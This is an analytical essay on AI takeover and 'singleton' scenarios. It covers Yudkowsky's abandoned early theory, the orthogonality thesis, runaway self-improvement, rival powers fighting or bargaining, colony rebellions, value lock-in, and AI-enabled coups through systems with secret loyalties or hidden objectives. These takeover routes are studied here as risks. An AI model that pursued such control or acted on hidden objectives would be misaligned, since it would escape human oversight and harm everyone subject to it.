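Yudkowsky (1998) set out the "Interim logic" by which a mind with no goals could acquire one. If every goal has zero value, nothing the mind does matters, so it can safely act as if at least one goal has some value. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing matters, an action worth 10 otherwise has an expected value of 5, and one worth 4 has an expected value of 2, so the first is still better. He reasoned that people had failed to discover what was valuable, so they should build a superintelligence to find out.

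Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with this. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels every possible mind is also what people mean by "right". But a mind can understand what people call right and have no tendency to do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he added that an empty mind could not even start looking for what is right, because it would need some procedure for thinking and some idea of what counted as an answer.

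Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that people, including Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, might prefer not to die even if life had no meaning. Yudkowsky saw this as a small gap in an otherwise perfect theory, and set out to design a backup morality for an AI that found no goals by pure logic. This made him consider for the first time how programmers could put values into a machine.

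The theory collapsed in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He was writing a story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalled comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and seeing all three as "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. That description doesn't limit which possibilities, so the same process could steer towards happy people or paperclips, depending on the goal someone gave it. He realised that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, and turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

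Yudkowsky now considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. In his later view, minds that can modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the goals they start with. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself might therefore determine the future. Bostrom made a very similar argument in 1998.

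Bostrom later called the independence of goals and intelligence the "orthogonality thesis". *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends a narrower version, that people who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so the minds people actually build could still converge on similar goals. But anyone who relies on convergence needs a reason for it beyond high intelligence.

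### From a runaway to a single power

If goals do not converge, the argument from recursive self-improvement to a singleton has four steps: one system's abilities grow at a runaway pace, it gains a decisive lead, it uses that lead to eliminate or control every rival, and its values stay fixed from then on.

In May 1998 Clemmensen argued that a person and a computer working together would improve the computer so rapidly that there was no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first took over the world. He also held that humans could not analyze any of the superintelligence's decisions. It is hard to believe both, because predicting that it would take over the world requires analyzing one of its decisions.

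The first step requires returns to research above 1 and no bottleneck that cancels them. The evidence does not settle whether these conditions hold. The second step depends on whether the leader's abilities double faster than rivals can copy its methods.

The third step requires more than a lead. In 1998 Sandberg listed the conditions for a "dominant technology". Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing something similar, able to detect attempts to do so, and willing to act even if desperate rivals might strike back irrationally. It would also have to be impossible to stop with any other technology, including simple methods such as hiding. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States had the only ones from 1945 to 1949 and did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence might be much better at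 detection than the United States was, but it would still have to be willing to act.

Economic success is different from political control. A company that dominated most industries, like UberTool in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, would still depend on courts to protect its property unless it could defend the property itself.

The fourth step relies on Gandhi refusing the pill, which assumes that he knows what it does. A mind that cannot predict how a change to itself will affect its values might lose them by accident. This is a serious gap for AI systems built from neural networks, because their developers train them and cannot simply write down their goals. Such a system would have to work out how to give its successor the right values, much as its own developers did. It might succeed, since a superintelligence should be better at this than people are, but the first few rounds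 of self-improvement would come before it was superintelligent.

If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the previous ones, all four would hold in 24 per cent of cases. The chance of a singleton would be higher, because one can also form without a runaway.

### Fast or slow change, one or many powers

The speed of the change and the number of surviving powers give four combinations.

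| | One power survives | Several powers survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change | One project outgrows the world, and its values decide the end-state | Several projects explode together, then fight, bargain or separate |
| Slow change | States gradually form a world government | Growth speeds up across a competitive economy, and selection continues |

A fast transition that leaves one power in control would end selection between powers almost immediately. Competition would have had little time to change anyone's values, which is an advantage if the project that gains control has good values. But nobody outside the project would have had time to examine or correct those values.

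Hanson expects a slow change that leaves many powers. In such a change, people have the most time to react, and selection has the most time to work. Rivals can copy one another's improvements and punish one another's mistakes, but each has to give up whatever slows its growth.

A world government that forms gradually is harder to classify, because it combines smooth acceleration with the end-state that people usually associate with a runaway machine. Bostrom thought support for one might grow as arms races and similar problems became more obvious, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Better surveillance and lie detection would make such a government easier to run, while encryption might make a centralized one harder to establish.

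A singleton can stop selection, but it would start with the results of earlier selection, so the date of its foundation would matter a great deal. If it formed after the power growing at 10 per cent had competed with its art-loving rival for five centuries, the art-lovers would hold about one ten-thousandth of the resources, and presumably a similarly small share of the influence on the constitution. Anyone who wants a world government to protect human values should therefore want it to form before competition has changed what most of the powerful care about.

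An explosion could realistically start in several places at once, since three leading laboratories have automated their coding at about the same time. Suppose three equally strong powers emerge, and war between them would destroy 40 per cent of all resources. A power with a one-in-three chance of winning the remaining 60 per cent can expect 20 per cent of the original total from war, compared with 33 per cent from an equal division. It should fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 56 per cent. At most one of the three can have a chance that high, but all three might believe they do.

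If they agreed to divide everything, each would need to know that the others would keep the agreement. Bostrom describes minds that let allies inspect and alter their motives, which could provide this assurance. Once the three could enforce the agreement against anyone, they would together be a singleton whose goal is a compromise. A fast change that leaves many powers could therefore lead to a single power soon after the explosion. This would not happen if one of them cared only about total victory, or if they found no way to make binding promises.

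Independent groups might also separate. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes them sending waves of colonists in different directions, after which they could never coordinate again. Competition between them would then be as permanent as control by a single decision-maker.

### Distance and internal drift

The speed of light makes it hard for a single ruler to govern many stars. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a governor on one side who asked the other side for instructions would wait about 200,000 years for a reply. If two regions are so far apart that neither can affect the other, Bostrom's definition allows each to have its own singleton. Colonies at intermediate distances are the problem, because they are too far away to govern but close enough to become rivals.

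Bostrom answers that the singleton could make every colonist want to obey its basic laws, including a law that the colonist's descendants must want the same. Checks would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of a new colony rebelling would approach zero. The singleton could also postpone colonization until it had the technology to instill these desires reliably.

Even a chance of rebellion that approaches zero may not be low enough to prevent one. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a one-in-a-million chance of rebellion at each would produce about 100,000 rebel colonies. If colonists spread outwards forever at a constant speed, the number of new colonies each year would grow with the square of the elapsed time. The chance of rebellion at each new colony would then have to fall faster than the inverse cube of the elapsed time, or the expected number of rebellions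 would grow without limit.

A few rebels need not bring the singleton down, however, because loyal neighbours would surround most of them. Yudkowsky pointed out in 1998 that the edge of a civilization expanding at the speed of light would always be less advanced than its centre, which should help the centre defeat any rebellion it could reach. Rebels at the frontier would be more dangerous, because they could keep moving outwards and no pursuer could catch them.

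Values could also drift without a rebellion. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions staffed by AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Digital error correction could preserve a record of the institution's original values for billions of years. The systems acting on those values might still change as they learn, so the institution could reset them frequently or consult a fresh copy of an original mind before important decisions.

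The institution could also put questions to many systems with different experience and follow the majority. If 11 systems each judged a case wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in about one case in 3,400. But voting would not help if the same experience misled all of them in the same way. As a last resort, the institution could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

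### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

The more reliably a singleton prevents drift, the worse it is if its values are bad. Bostrom admits that creating one makes all of civilization depend on a single decision-maker. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and foreign examples can encourage reform. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good one could keep a variety of societies inside it as insurance, but a tyrant would have no reason to do so.

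His better reply is that others might create a singleton even if one group refuses to. A state or small group with a decisive technological advantage might impose one by force, whereas a singleton created by agreement beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This is a reason to negotiate early, but it doesn't justify trying to create a singleton by force, because the attempt could start the war it was meant to prevent.

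A tyrant might not need runaway technological progress to take power. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help someone seize a state and establish totalitarian rule. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal because someone had given them hidden objectives, a danger Davidson and colleagues described in 2025. AI could also make surveillance much more thorough, or its developers could succeed in aligning it with bad values.

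The first two would remove an important obstacle to coups. A plotter today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and the coup may fail if enough of them refuse. If machines did their work, the plotter would need only the machines to obey. Auditors could look for secret loyalties and laboratories could secure their training process, but the threat was described only recently and researchers have done little empirical work on it. After a coup in one country, the new ruler would still have to defeat or absorb other states to form a singleton.

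Past tyrannies have ended through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new values or internal rebellion. A singleton has no foreign enemies, and machines need not age. Error correction could preserve its values, and *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could cheaply watch everyone who might threaten it. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilization or ran out of resources. It calls an important feature of the future "locked in" once far fewer outcomes remain possible for it. The paper argues that this kind of lock-in would be feasible, but discusses its likelihood much less.

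Even a regime that starts out insecure could last. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a world government that can hold power for a short period uses that time to secure a longer one. Suppose a government has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year. If the risk never changes, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. If the government halves the risk every 50 years, its chance of never falling is about 37 per cent.

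In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill, a philosopher, argues against the common view that human extinction is the only near-term event with predictable effects on the very distant future. He lists others that could have such effects, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. He considers these fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive, although in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* he says he is not very confident that they will happen.

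Well-meaning founders could also lock in a mistake. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, for what he considered unselfish reasons, and he later concluded that his design would have killed everyone. Less extreme errors might be harder to notice. For example, people who sincerely wanted justice in 1800 might have written a constitution that protected slavery forever.

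Founders could reduce this danger by fixing a procedure, such as democratic voting, and leaving the values open. But the voters' values could drift, or a faction could gradually change who can vote. A singleton must be open to new arguments to correct its founders' mistakes, but those arguments might also persuade it to abandon values that were right.
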